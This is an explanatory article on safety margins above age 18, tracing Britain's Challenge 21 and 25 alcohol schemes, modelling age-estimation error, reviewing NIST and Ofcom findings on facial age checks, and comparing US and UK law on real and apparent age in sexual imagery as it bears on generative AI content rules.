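# Safety margins above age 18 in generative AI content rules

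## What is a safety margin above 18, and where does the idea come from?

A customer who looks about 20 tries to buy a bottle of wine at a British supermarket. The *legal age* for buying it is 18. The cashier can only estimate the customer's age by looking, and her estimate is the customer's *apparent age*. Because that estimate could be wrong, Britain's national retailers tell their staff to ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of being 18. The *challenge age* is the apparent age below which the seller must check further, in this case 25. The *safety margin*, or buffer, is the seven years between 18 and 25.

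The margin exists because the cashier's guess can be wrong in two ways. If she takes a 17-year-old for an adult and sells the wine, that is a *wrongful pass*. If she takes an adult for a possible minor and the adult leaves without the wine, that is a *wrongful refusal*. A higher challenge age makes wrongful passes rarer, but it also means she treats more adults as possible minors.

Some generative AI services, which produce text, pictures or video on request, apply a similar rule to sexual content. Under this *clearly-adult standard*, they allow such content only if the person or character shown is unmistakably an adult, and refuse it if the subject might be under 18. The shop rule is older and has a public record, including a decade of undercover tests.

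### From Challenge 21 to Challenge 25

In the late 1990s, Willner, Hart, Binmore and colleagues sent pairs of 13- and 16-year-olds into British shops and pubs to try to buy alcohol, making 470 attempts in the first round (*Alcohol sales to underage adolescents*, 2000). Swansea University's *The impact of alcohol test purchasing by underage adolescents* reports that sellers served 16-year-old girls in 88% of attempts and 16-year-old boys in 77%. In four out of five sales to 16-year-olds, sellers asked no questions. When sellers did ask, the children showed a card with their real date of birth, and half of the 16-year-olds were still sold alcohol.

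Some sellers seem to have misjudged the teenagers' ages, while others did not care. Willner and Rowe (2001), in *Alcohol Servers' Estimates of Young People's Ages*, showed 100 people who sold alcohol in Wales 80 photographs, for about five seconds each, and asked how old each person was. Some of the photographs were of the same teenagers who had gone out to buy. The sellers put 16-year-old boys at 18 or over in 38% of their estimates, and 16-year-old girls in 56%. They also guessed too low for people of 20 and 22. But when Willner and Rowe compared the guesses with the actual sales, misjudged age accounted for only about half of the sales. A safety margin can help when sellers guess wrong, but it can do little about a seller who guesses right and sells anyway.

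The industry schemes date from the mid-2000s. According to *About Challenge 25*, published by the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), the Home Secretary called the big retailers together in 2005 after poor results in the government's test purchases, in which volunteers under 18 try to buy alcohol under official supervision. The retailers formed RASG and commissioned research into why shops were selling alcohol to under-18s. The main finding was that checkout staff had trouble guessing a customer's age, which they found "incredibly difficult". Some also feared confrontation, since customers can turn aggressive when a cashier asks for proof of age. RASG does not name the research, but it may be a 2006 Lancaster University study of cashiers. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, RASG members helped to pay for the Lancaster study, and the researchers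 presented it to RASG and the Home Office.

Under Challenge 21, staff ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 21. A customer wrongly judged to be 21 is still usually over 18, so a cashier's mistake is less likely to lead to a sale to a child than if the cutoff were 18.

The trade bodies disagree about when this began. RASG says 2006. The Wine and Spirit Trade Association (WSTA) says RASG developed the campaign in 2005, which is compatible with a launch the year after. The British Beer and Pub Association (BBPA), in *Pub Operations*, dates its own Challenge 21 campaign to 2003, alongside the Licensing Act of that year. That date is hard to believe, because the association gave a different one at the time. Morning Advertiser's *One million under-18s refused drink in pubs each month* (2007) described the campaign as one year old in May 2007, so May 2006 is the better date for pubs.

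The move to 25 is less contested. RASG and WSTA both say it happened in shops in 2009, while pubs stayed at 21. RASG thought that a larger buffer might have a larger effect. WSTA adds that shop workers, who faced heavier personal consequences for an illegal sale, had asked for a wider margin of error. The Grocer, reporting the launch, said supporters also hoped to stop young adults from buying for friends under 18. Part of the extra four years was therefore aimed at a different offence, since a 19-year-old who buys for a 16-year-old is over 18 and so is not a wrongful pass.

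In Scotland the voluntary scheme became law. The Alcohol etc. (Scotland) Act 2010 added a paragraph to the *Licensing (Scotland) Act 2005*, in force from 1 October 2011, that requires every licensed premises to have a policy for establishing a customer's age if the customer appears to be under 25. The official explanatory notes, Scottish Government's *Alcohol etc. (Scotland) Act 2010* (2010), say that 25 is a minimum and that a shop could choose 30. According to the pubs' account, BBPA's *Challenge 25*, Scottish pubs launched a voluntary version in 2011, and it became compulsory for some 15,000 premises that October. England and Wales have no such number in law. RASG's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the legal minimum there is a policy of checking the age of people who appear to be under 18, which is a margin of zero, although many individual licences carry Challenge 25 as a condition.

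### Did the scheme reduce underage sales?

Underage sales did fall. The table gives the share of government tests that sellers failed by selling to someone under 18.

| Campaign | Pubs and bars | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2004 | 51% | 32% |
| November–December 2005 | 29% | 19% |
| May–June 2006 | 29% | 21% |
| May–July 2007 | 18% | 14% |

The 2004 row is from *The Independent*, and the next two are from the trade-press reports *Test-purchasing failure rate down at Christmas* and *Sales to under-18s show slight decrease*. The last row is from the *Morning Advertiser* report *Fewer pubs serve underage drinkers* (2007).

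Press reports made the improvement look bigger than this. Reuters' *Fewer outlets selling alcohol to youngsters* (2007) and the trade magazine Convenience Store both compared an overall rate of about 15% in 2007 with 50% in 2004. But 50% was roughly the 2004 rate for pubs alone. The 2004 counts (191 failing pubs, clubs and bars, and 466 failing off-licences) work out at about 36% overall. The 2004 percentages also count premises, while the 2007 percentages count attempts, of which testers made nearly 9,000 at 2,683 premises. A BBC report preserved in News Sniffer's *Underage drink sales down* says that 1,064 of those premises, or 40%, sold at least once. Comparing that 40% with the 2004 rate isn't fair either, because the 2007 testers averaged three visits per premises and went to places with a known problem, whereas earlier campaigns had mostly picked premises at random.

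The steepest drop in failed tests came between summer 2004 and the end of 2005. By RASG's own dating, Challenge 21 launched after that, so the scheme is unlikely to explain the drop. The failure rate for supermarkets alone fell from half in one summer to 17% at Christmas. The most likely explanation is pressure from the Home Secretary, who had the test results.

Between the tests of May and June 2006, which coincided with the pub launch, and those of summer 2007, the rate fell by about a third in both pubs and shops, even though testers had started choosing places more likely to sell to them. This is the best evidence that Challenge 21 had an effect, but it is a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group outside the scheme, at a time when a bar worker faced an £80 penalty for an illegal sale and a licensee a fine of up to £10,000.

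Swansea University instead attributes the fall in sales to legislation in 2001, which it says its own research prompted. By its account, the legislation gave sellers a reason to fear prosecution because it made test purchasing by minors lawful. In a telephone survey in the 1990s, only two of 95 sellers saw much chance of a penalty. The university estimates that 63% of sellers would have served a 15-year-old in 1999, against 24% in the Thames Valley in 2009–10 and 19% in West Yorkshire in 2012. The Thames Valley figure doesn't match the counts given, 70 sales in 207 attempts, which come to 34%. The university also cites a 2012 evaluation in Scotland, where Challenge 25 had just become compulsory, in which test purchasing was rated the most useful measure. Both parties have an interest in their own explanation, since the university was documenting the influence of its research for an official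 assessment and RASG promotes its own scheme.

RASG's broader claims are weaker. It reports that alcohol consumption among people aged 16 to 24 has fallen by 24% since Challenge 21 began. But most people in that age group are adults, who can buy alcohol once they show ID, so it is hard to see how the scheme would make them drink less. Swansea University reports that the share of 11- to 15-year-olds who had drunk in the past week halved between 2001 and 2011, a period that began five years before the scheme.

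Staff do not always apply the challenge age shown on a poster. Companies check this by sending in buyers aged 18 or 19, who can legally buy alcohol but should be asked for proof of age. MSHB's *Age Verification Update* describes one set of these audits by the checking company Serve Legal, in which shops passed 89% of over 5,000 visits, while about a third of buyers got a drink in 668 visits to pubs. Making the check a legal requirement does not guarantee better compliance. Lithuania sets its legal purchasing age at 20 and requires sellers to ask anyone under 25 for a document, yet *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age* found that staff were willing to sell to young adult testers in 107 of 239 visits.

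On balance, Challenge 21 probably helped as part of a package that also included staff training, posters for cashiers to point to, and an instruction to managers never to overrule a challenge. The figures do not separate the effect of the margin from that of the other measures, and they provide even less evidence about the effect of moving from 21 to 25. Local failure rates after 2009 range from zero in 47 attempts in Newcastle to 24% in Swansea, and vary too much for any useful comparison.

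### Looking young triggers a request for proof

Under Challenge 25, a customer who is 20 and looks it can still buy wine if she shows her passport. The cashier uses her appearance only to decide whether to ask for proof of age. The passport is a *second check*, meaning better evidence that can overturn a first judgement from appearance. RASG's *Challenge 25* states that if the customer cannot prove her age, the sale must not go ahead.

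*18 or 21* (Johnston, 2011) recounts that the Scottish Government first proposed raising the legal age for buying alcohol in shops to 21. The Scottish Parliament refused, but the Act it passed set a challenge age of 25. The Scottish Government's guidance for licensing boards, *Alcohol etc. (Scotland) Act 2010*, states that the legal age remains 18. A legal age of 21 would have barred every 19-year-old, whatever documents they carried, whereas a challenge age of 25 delays a 19-year-old by a few seconds if they have their documents to hand.

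That proviso matters because some adults are refused. In 2007 the British Beer and Pub Association announced that pubs were turning away over a million people a month "for being under 18 or failing to have the right proof of age". Its spokesman referred to them all as under-18s. Some must have been adults without a passport, a driving licence or an approved proof-of-age card, the only documents the campaign accepted. The association therefore counted wrongful refusals as successes. RASG concedes that staff occasionally challenge people well over 25.

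The second check must also use a different kind of evidence from the first. In August 2026 the British government laid an Order before Parliament that would let sellers in England and Wales accept digital proof of age, according to John Gaunt & Partners' *Digital Proofs of Age for Alcohol Sales* (2026). The proposed rules, then awaiting approval, would exclude tools that estimate age, according to MLex's *Conditions for alcohol sale digital ID checks clarified by UK government* (2026), so a machine's estimate could not be used to confirm a first guess.

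### Whose age does an AI service judge?

A shop has to consider only the buyer's age, but a generative AI service may have to consider three ages. The shop rule fits some of them better than others.

For the *user*, the person typing the request, the shop rule applies almost unchanged, with software instead of a cashier judging the person's age. Yoti, a company that sells age checks, says that many businesses set its software for estimating age from a face to a threshold of 25, and that anyone estimated to be younger can then show an identity document.

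A *real person in an uploaded picture* may be someone other than the user, and may not know that the picture is in use. This person has a date of birth, so the service's judgment of their age can be right or wrong. A document could in principle prove their age, but the service often has only the picture.

An *invented person or character* has no date of birth. A picture gives the character an apparent age, and a prompt, profile or story may give a *stated age*. The two can disagree, and no identity document can settle which is right. Here, a wrongful pass means that the service treats a depicted minor as an adult, and a wrongful refusal means that it treats a depicted adult as possibly under age.

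The rest of the discussion mainly covers real people in pictures and invented people. It includes age checks on users where they provide evidence about how much a face reveals about age.

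## How does a margin absorb error, and how wide must it be?

Cashiers and computer programs that judge age from a face are often a little wrong and occasionally very wrong. A safety margin works because big errors are rarer than small ones. A 17-year-old gets past a challenge age of 18 if the estimate is one year too high, but gets past a challenge age of 25 only if it is eight years too high. How wide the margin should be therefore depends on how often errors of each size occur, and on how much worse it is to pass a minor than to refuse an adult.

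### The chance that a 17-year-old passes

The simplest model treats the estimate as the person's true age plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is as likely to be upwards as downwards. The standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely the estimates scatter. About two-thirds of them fall within *s* years of the true age, and about 95% fall within 2*s* years.

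Call the true age *a* and the challenge age *T*. The person passes if the error is at least *T* − *a* years. Dividing that gap by *s* converts it into standard deviations, and the bell curve then gives the probability:

P(estimate ≥ T) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

Tests of age-estimation software usually report the *mean absolute error*, which is the average size of the difference between estimated and true age, instead of *s*. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the mean absolute error is *s* × √(2/π), or about 0.8*s*.

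If errors in estimated age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (*s*) of 3.5 years, the mean absolute error is about 2.8 years. A 17-year-old is 8 years, or 2.29 standard deviations, below a challenge age of 25, so only 1.1% of 17-year-olds would pass. The same calculation gives the pass rate at other ages.

| True age | Passes at T = 18 | Passes at T = 21 | Passes at T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
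| 14 | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 39% | 13% | 1% |
| 22 | 87% | 61% | 20% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 99% | 92% |

With no margin, 39% of 17-year-olds pass. A three-year margin cuts that to 13%, and a seven-year margin cuts it to 1%. But the service also wrongly refuses more 22-year-olds as the margin widens, from 13% with no margin to 39% at three years and 80% at seven.

The first few years of margin stop more 17-year-olds for each 22-year-old refused than later years do. Raising the challenge age from 18 to 21 stops 26 more of every 100 17-year-olds and refuses 26 more of every 100 22-year-olds. Raising it from 21 to 25 stops only about 12 more 17-year-olds and refuses 42 more 22-year-olds. Going beyond 25 adds almost no protection on this model. A challenge age of 28 stops one more 17-year-old in 100 than 25 does, and refuses 15 more 22-year-olds.

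The required width also scales with *s*, so no single challenge age is right for every method. To let through only 1% of 17-year-olds, the challenge age has to be about 25 if *s* is 3.5. A more accurate method with *s* = 2 would need a challenge age just under 22, and a less accurate one with *s* = 5 would need almost 29.

All of this assumes that the subject has a true age that the estimate can get wrong, so the model is at best an analogy for invented characters.

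### Weighing a wrongful pass against a wrongful refusal

The model gives the rate of each mistake, but someone has to decide how bad each one is before weighing one against the other.

Suppose a wrongful pass is *k* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the service thinks there is a probability *p* that the subject is a minor. If it allows the request, the expected harm is *k* × *p*. If it refuses, the expected harm is 1 − *p*, the chance that the subject was an adult after all. Refusing is better when *k* × *p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

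p > 1 / (1 + k)

If wrongly passing a minor is as bad as wrongly refusing an adult, the service should refuse only when the subject is more likely than not a minor. If wrongly passing a minor is 9 times as bad, the service should refuse whenever the probability that the subject is a minor is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

Choosing a challenge age from this also requires an assumption about who comes to be checked. If every age is equally common and *s* = 3.5, the true age of a person whose estimate is 25 follows a bell curve centred on 25, and the chance that they are under 18 is 2.3%. For an estimate of 21, the chance is about 20%. A challenge age of 25 is therefore the right choice for someone who thinks a wrongful pass is about 43 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while 21 suits someone who thinks it is only about 4 times as bad.

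In practice, ages are not equally common. If minors are only a tenth as common among the people checked, the odds that a person with an estimated age of 21 is under 18 fall tenfold, and the probability drops from 20% to 2.4%. A service with *k* = 20, which refuses anyone with more than a 4.8% chance of being under 18, should refuse that person in the first case and allow them in the second, even though the estimate is the same. The next table shows the best challenge age for different values of *k* and shares of minors, again with *s* = 3.5.

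| k | Minors as common as adults, per year of age | A tenth as common | A hundredth as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 22.7 |

The figure of 13.3 follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd. If almost nobody in the queue is a minor, most people who look 15 are young-looking adults, and refusing them all does more harm than good unless *k* is large. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable probably thinks *k* should be higher than 10.

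The table also shows that even a tenfold disagreement about *k* moves the challenge age by only a few years. Someone who sets *k* at 1,000 instead of 100 would set the challenge age 2.6 years higher if minors are as common as adults, and 4.7 years higher if they are a hundredth as common. But the challenge age has no upper limit. Where minors are as common as adults, each further tenfold increase in *k* adds about two years, and at a million the challenge age is nearly 35. Someone who holds that no number of refused adults could outweigh one wrongful pass is in effect making *k* infinite, which makes 1/(1 + *k*) zero. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so the service would have to refuse everybody, including people who look 60. That position supports banning the content altogether, but it gives a service no basis for choosing a challenge age of 25 over 40.

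The size of *k* also depends on whether a refusal can be overturned. If a second check is available, a wrongly refused adult loses the time it takes to show a passport, so *k* can reasonably be large. Without one, the adult loses the whole request, so *k* should be smaller even if a wrongful pass is considered just as bad.

### How software performed in NIST's test

The best public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-analysis software. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran six commercial prototypes on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages the authorities had on record. The photographs came from visa applications at US consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, interviews at US immigration offices, and webcams at the US border.

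Hanaoka and colleagues call a wrongful pass a *false positive* and a wrongful refusal a *false negative*. They rejected the argument that refusing adults between 18 and 25 should count for less because those adults should expect some inconvenience. Their reason was that a challenge age exists only to make up for imperfect technology. NIST does not always use the terms this way, however. In a report card on a program from the company Daon, NIST (2026) uses "false positive" for anyone under the challenge age whom the program estimates to be over it, so a 20-year-old who passes a challenge age of 25 counts as an error.

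The table gives the 2024 results for the immigration-office photographs, which show the face from the front against a plain background. The rates for 17-year-olds are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, so they hide differences between groups. The rates for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

| Program | 17-year-olds passed, T = 25 | 17-year-olds passed, T = 28 | Adults refused, T = 25 | Adults refused, T = 28 |
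|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| ROC | 10.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Yoti | 11.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Dermalog | 13.4% | 4.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| Unissey | 19.1% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Neurotechnology | 35.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| *A perfect program (calculated)* | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

The bottom row, which is not from NIST, shows a program that never makes a mistake. At a challenge age of 25, it would still refuse every 18- to 24-year-old, and those are 7 of the 54 ages counted, or 13%. All six real programs refused fewer adults than that because they took some young adults for older than they were. So nearly all of the wrongful refusals at this threshold come from the margin itself, and better software will reduce them only if someone uses the improvement to lower the challenge age.

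An average over ages 18 to 71 understates the burden on young adults, because most 50-year-olds pass with any program and almost all the refusals fall on people in their late teens and twenties. With a challenge age of 25, the programs refused between 54% (Neurotechnology) and 83% (Incode) of 20-year-olds.

Hanaoka and colleagues also tested challenge ages of 22 and 31. At 22, the programs refused between 4.0% and 7.5% of adults, and at 31 between 19.9% and 30.8%. Their overview also gives a summary rate of wrongful passes at each threshold, combining several ages. They meant this rate to count 17-year-olds most, on the assumption that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past a check. The weights in the May 2024 edition appear to be reversed. A recalculation from the separate rates for ages 14 to 17 reproduces all six published summary rates for a challenge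 age of 25, but only if 14-year-olds count most. With the intended weights, Incode's rate would be about 3.9% instead of the published 1.2%, and ROC's about 8.5% instead of 3.0%. The difference is large because wrongful passes are much more common among older teenagers. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's program passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds.

The software has since improved. The test stays open to new entries, and Hanaoka and colleagues had updated the report twelve times by the end of August 2025. In the first edition, NIST's headline measure for a challenge age of 25, called Challenge 25, ranged from 0.047 to 0.353, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Those figures are the same as the rates for 17-year-olds in the table, so the measure is probably the rate at that age. By October 2024 the French company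 Idemia had the best result, 0.024 ± 0.011, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. In May 2026 the best result was 0.017 ± 0.010, from a newer Dermalog program, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

A rate of 0.017 means that about one 17-year-old in 60 passes, though the uncertainty range runs from one in 37 to one in 140. This is clearly better than the best program of May 2024, but not clearly better than that of October 2024, because the two ranges overlap. Biometric Update does not give the Dermalog program's rate of wrongful refusals at the same threshold. It is unlikely to be far from 13%, since a program that so rarely passes a 17-year-old will rarely put a 20-year-old above 25 either. The same article reports wrongful-refusal rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men from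 Entrust's Onfido program, but it does not give the challenge age, so these rates cannot be compared with Dermalog's result.

The headline rates also come from good photographs. The border photographs are smaller, often badly lit and sometimes taken at an angle. On these, the 2024 programs passed between 13% and 33% by the same measure, and the best rate was nearly three times as high as on the immigration-office photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up, and all their subjects were real people, so the rates do not directly measure how the programs perform on drawings or generated faces.

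### Why the real programs did worse than the bell curve predicts

The 2024 programs passed far more 17-year-olds than the simple model predicts. On the immigration-office photographs, Incode's mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 was 3.0 years. If its errors followed a centred bell curve, *s* would be about 3.8 and roughly 1.7% of 17-year-olds would pass at 25, but the measured rate was 4.7%. For ROC, the model predicts 3.4%, and the measured rate was 10.3%. People recorded as 17 are on average seventeen and a half, which explains part of the gap, but allowing for that raises the predictions only to about 2.3% and 4.4%.

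The likely reasons are that the errors are not centred on the true age, don't follow a bell curve, or both. Neither problem shows up in the mean absolute error. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using that measure to judge an age check because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high.

*Bias* is an error that keeps the same direction. One example in NIST's data comes from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six programs on 1,991 of his self-portraits, taken when he was between 20 and 43. All six programs overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and almost never underestimated it. The estimates also changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day's picture to the next, but for most of the programs the bias was larger than these daily changes. Hanaoka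 and colleagues could not say why the programs overestimated his age. Something about his appearance may suggest greater age, or the programs may be using information from outside the face.

One man's case shows little about how common such a bias is, but the model shows how it would affect a margin. If a program consistently estimates a 17-year-old as five years too old, he has the same chance of passing as a 22-year-old. At a challenge age of 25, he passes 20% of the time instead of 1%, and the challenge age would have to be 30 to reduce that to 1% again. If the program consistently estimates a 22-year-old as five years too young, the service will refuse her about 99% of the time, however often she tries.

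Repeated estimates can reduce random error but not bias. If a service averages four independent estimates of the same person's age, *s* falls by half, and so does the margin it needs. The same distinction affects how to read a rate such as 1.7%, which could mean that every 17-year-old has a small chance of passing at each attempt, or that a few 17-year-olds who look much older pass nearly every time. NIST's published rates do not distinguish between the two. Limiting the number of attempts helps protect the margin in the first case but makes little difference in the second.

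Better evidence about the individual can reduce bias, which a wider margin cannot do. In slides about the evaluation, NIST describes a trial in which programs also received an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age when it was taken. The mean absolute error of Idemia's program fell from 3.02 years to 1.99, and that of Neurotechnology's from 5.49 to 3.63. Yoti's improved less, from 3.00 to 2.61. Such improvements would be expected if part of each person's error is permanent, because the earlier photograph reveals it.

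The bell curve also underestimates how common extreme errors are. Half of ROC's estimates for mugshots of 18- to 24-year-olds were within 1.7 years of the true age. If the errors followed a bell curve, the mean absolute error would be 2.0 years. It was actually 2.3 years, because some estimates were a long way off.

A made-up example shows why a few bad estimates matter. Suppose a program has *s* = 3 on 95% of pictures but *s* = 8 on the other 5%, perhaps because the light is poor. At a challenge age of 25, it passes 1.2% of 17-year-olds, almost the same as the simple model with *s* = 3.5. At a challenge age of 30, the simple model predicts that one 17-year-old in 10,000 will pass, but this program passes about one in 380. Nearly all of those passes come from the 5% of pictures with larger errors, so the service would do better to detect such pictures and decline to judge them than to widen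 the margin further.

### Ofcom's advice to use a challenge age

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires pornography sites and some other services to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from certain content. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) lists estimating age from a face among the methods that can meet that standard, and states that any provider using age estimation should use a challenge age.

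Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July, says that services should set the challenge age "according to the technical accuracy of the method". Ofcom's summary of its criteria doesn't specify an age, whereas Scottish licensing law specifies 25.

The error model partly supports Ofcom. In NIST's 2024 test, the same challenge age of 25 let through 5% of 17-year-olds with one program and 35% with another, so the protection from a fixed number would have depended heavily on which software a service had bought. But a service that knows its *s* can't set a challenge age until it also knows what share of 17-year-olds it may let through, or what value of *k* the regulator has in mind. Two services with identical software could choose 20 and 25, and each could say that it had taken accuracy into account. It would be more useful for Ofcom to name a maximum wrongful-pass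 rate for 17-year-olds, measured on the kind of picture the service receives. Each service could then work out its own challenge age.

The July 2026 report shows what services did without such a number. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from 32 services, mostly about the second half of 2025. The sample does not represent the whole industry. Of the 29 services that estimated age from faces, just under two-thirds applied a challenge age. These ages ranged from 20 to 25, most commonly 21.

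Challenge ages were missing most often outside pornography. Four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an age check used face estimation with no challenge age, and so did several of the four dating services. Only two pornography services used software without one. One described its software as a "no threshold model", and the other said its software gave a yes-or-no answer. Ofcom called the absence of a challenge age "concerning" and said it was taking the matter up with the services. The dating services have since begun to introduce challenge ages.

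A yes-or-no program can have a margin too. If it works out the probability that a person is a minor and answers "adult" only when that probability is very low, it applies the cost rule directly. Where a challenge age is not technically feasible, Ofcom will accept another mechanism that is equally good at preventing wrongful passes. The service has to show that the mechanism meets this standard, and there is no reason to presume that it does. Hanaoka and colleagues found that yes-or-no programs did no better than programs that estimate an age and compare it with a threshold.

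Evidence on teenagers' use of dating apps fits the idea that a missing margin matters, but does not isolate its effect. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, the same share as in May, before the child-safety duties took effect. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app over the month, which suggests that some of them got past the check. However, the December figure rests on a sample of 118 teenagers. Two of the four dating services also had no way to tell a live face from a photograph, which would let children through whatever the challenge age.

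To apply the cost rule, a service needs to know how many minors are among the users it checks, but it cannot easily find this out from its own records. Across the services Ofcom studied, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check were assessed as 18 or over, or as above the challenge age where there was one. The other 42% include both minors and adults who looked too young. A higher challenge age would move more adults into that group even if the service's users stayed the same. Ofcom advises services to track the pass rate and investigate if it is unusually high or low. The rate is a sensible warning sign, but it does not show the true share of minors.

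Most of these services use a challenge age of 21, but the best results from NIST, including the rate of 0.017, are for a challenge age of 25. If the best program's errors followed a centred bell curve, it would pass about 14% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 21. Real errors do not follow the curve exactly, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Even so, a service that quotes the Challenge 25 result while using a threshold of 21 is probably claiming several times more protection than it provides.

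## Does the law look at real age or at apparent age?

In the criminal law on sexual images, an offence may depend on a person's real age or on their apparent age. A 23-year-old who looks 16 is an adult under a real-age test, but under an apparent-age test a court may treat a picture of her as a picture of a child. An invented person has no date of birth, so a court has only appearance and any stated age to go on. Most of these laws draw the line at 18, even in countries where the age of consent is 16 or lower.

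### The United States: from "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when the images were not obscene. Its main reason was that making such images harms the children in them. The Court added that anyone who needed such a scene for artistic reasons could use an adult who looked younger, so the ban depended on the performer's real age.

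Congress changed this in 1996 with the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which banned any sexually explicit picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor. According to the US Department of Justice's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Congress had found that new technology could produce pictures that an unsuspecting viewer could hardly tell from photographs of real children. Distributors had a defence if they could show that all the actors were adults. The Act gave no such defence to people charged with possessing the same film, or to people who had made a picture on a computer without any actors.

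In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the words "appears to be". The government could not justify them as a ban on obscenity. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value. The 1996 Act required none of this, so it could have covered a serious film of *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13. The government could not rely on *Ferber* either, because a picture made with adults or by computer "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Act would also have banned the use of young-looking adult actors, which the Court had suggested as an alternative in 1982.

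The government argued that such pictures could encourage abusers, and that better technology would make it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child. The Court found the link to later abuse too indirect. It also refused to let the government ban lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. The O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* attributes the decision to overbreadth, meaning the Act covered a substantial amount of lawful speech. Justice O'Connor dissented in part. She agreed that Congress could not ban pictures of young-looking adults, but would have upheld the ban on computer-generated pictures by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

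Congress then adopted almost the same words. A 2002 bill, set out in *House Report 107-526*, would have covered computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a minor, and the PROTECT Act of 2003 made a similar clause law. Under the US Code's definition, an image meets this test only if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an *actual* minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

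Congress also widened the defence, so a defendant can now escape conviction under this clause by proving that everyone shown was an adult, or that nobody used a real minor to make the picture. It is unclear how that defence applies to a model trained partly on photographs of minors. The defence is unavailable under a separate clause, which the Court did not strike down in 2002, on pictures altered to show an identifiable real minor. Under that clause, a 17-year-old who looks 25 is still a minor.

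Drawings come under obscenity law instead. The relevant section, OpenJurist's *18 USC 1466A*, is titled "Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children". It applies to visual depictions of any kind, and prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists. One version of the offence requires that the picture depict a minor and be obscene. Another keeps the words "appears to be" and requires only that certain graphic pictures lack serious value. A trial court in Iowa held the second version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), but an appeals court rejected a similar challenge in *United States v. Dean* (2011).

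In 2024, prosecutors used the same section against realistic AI images in *United States v. Anderegg*. This lets them avoid arguing over whether the "indistinguishable" clause is constitutional, since that clause, like the provision the Supreme Court struck down in 2002, covers images made without any child.

### The United Kingdom: the impression a picture gives

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors in England and Wales to first ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, they should treat it as a photograph or a pseudo-photograph, which is an image that appears to be a photograph. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers both, and realistic AI images can fall into this group. Other computer graphics, cartoons, manga and drawings come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

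The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child. If the person has a mix of adult and child features, the "predominant impression conveyed" decides whether the image counts. Parliament added this rule on mixed features to the 1978 Act in 1994 and repeated it for non-photographic images in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The 2009 Act expressly includes imaginary people, and neither Act exempts a character whose stated age is 18 or more.

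For an ordinary photograph of a real person, the legal test is the person's real age. But if nobody can identify the person, the jury may have only the picture to judge by. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that age is a question of fact for the jury and that, since *R v Land* (1998), courts do not admit expert evidence on it. In such cases, the jury in practice judges real age from appearance. The CPS adds that most cases are clear, and that prosecutors may not need to resolve a borderline image if it is one of many.

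AI editing can move a picture from the real-age test to the apparent-age test. If someone alters a photograph of a real adult and the result still looks like a photograph, it is probably a pseudo-photograph. On the wording of the 1978 Act, the impression of age it gives would then matter more than the adult's real age.

The 2009 Act makes it an offence to possess certain non-photographic images of children, but giving the impression of a child is only one of its requirements. The image must also be pornographic, which the Act's explanatory notes define as produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. It must show one of the listed kinds of content and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The law journal article *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013) argued that the offence was still too broad. These limits do not apply to a tracing of a photograph,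 because the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* makes images derived from photographs count as photographs. The 1978 Act would therefore still cover a photograph run through a cartoon filter.

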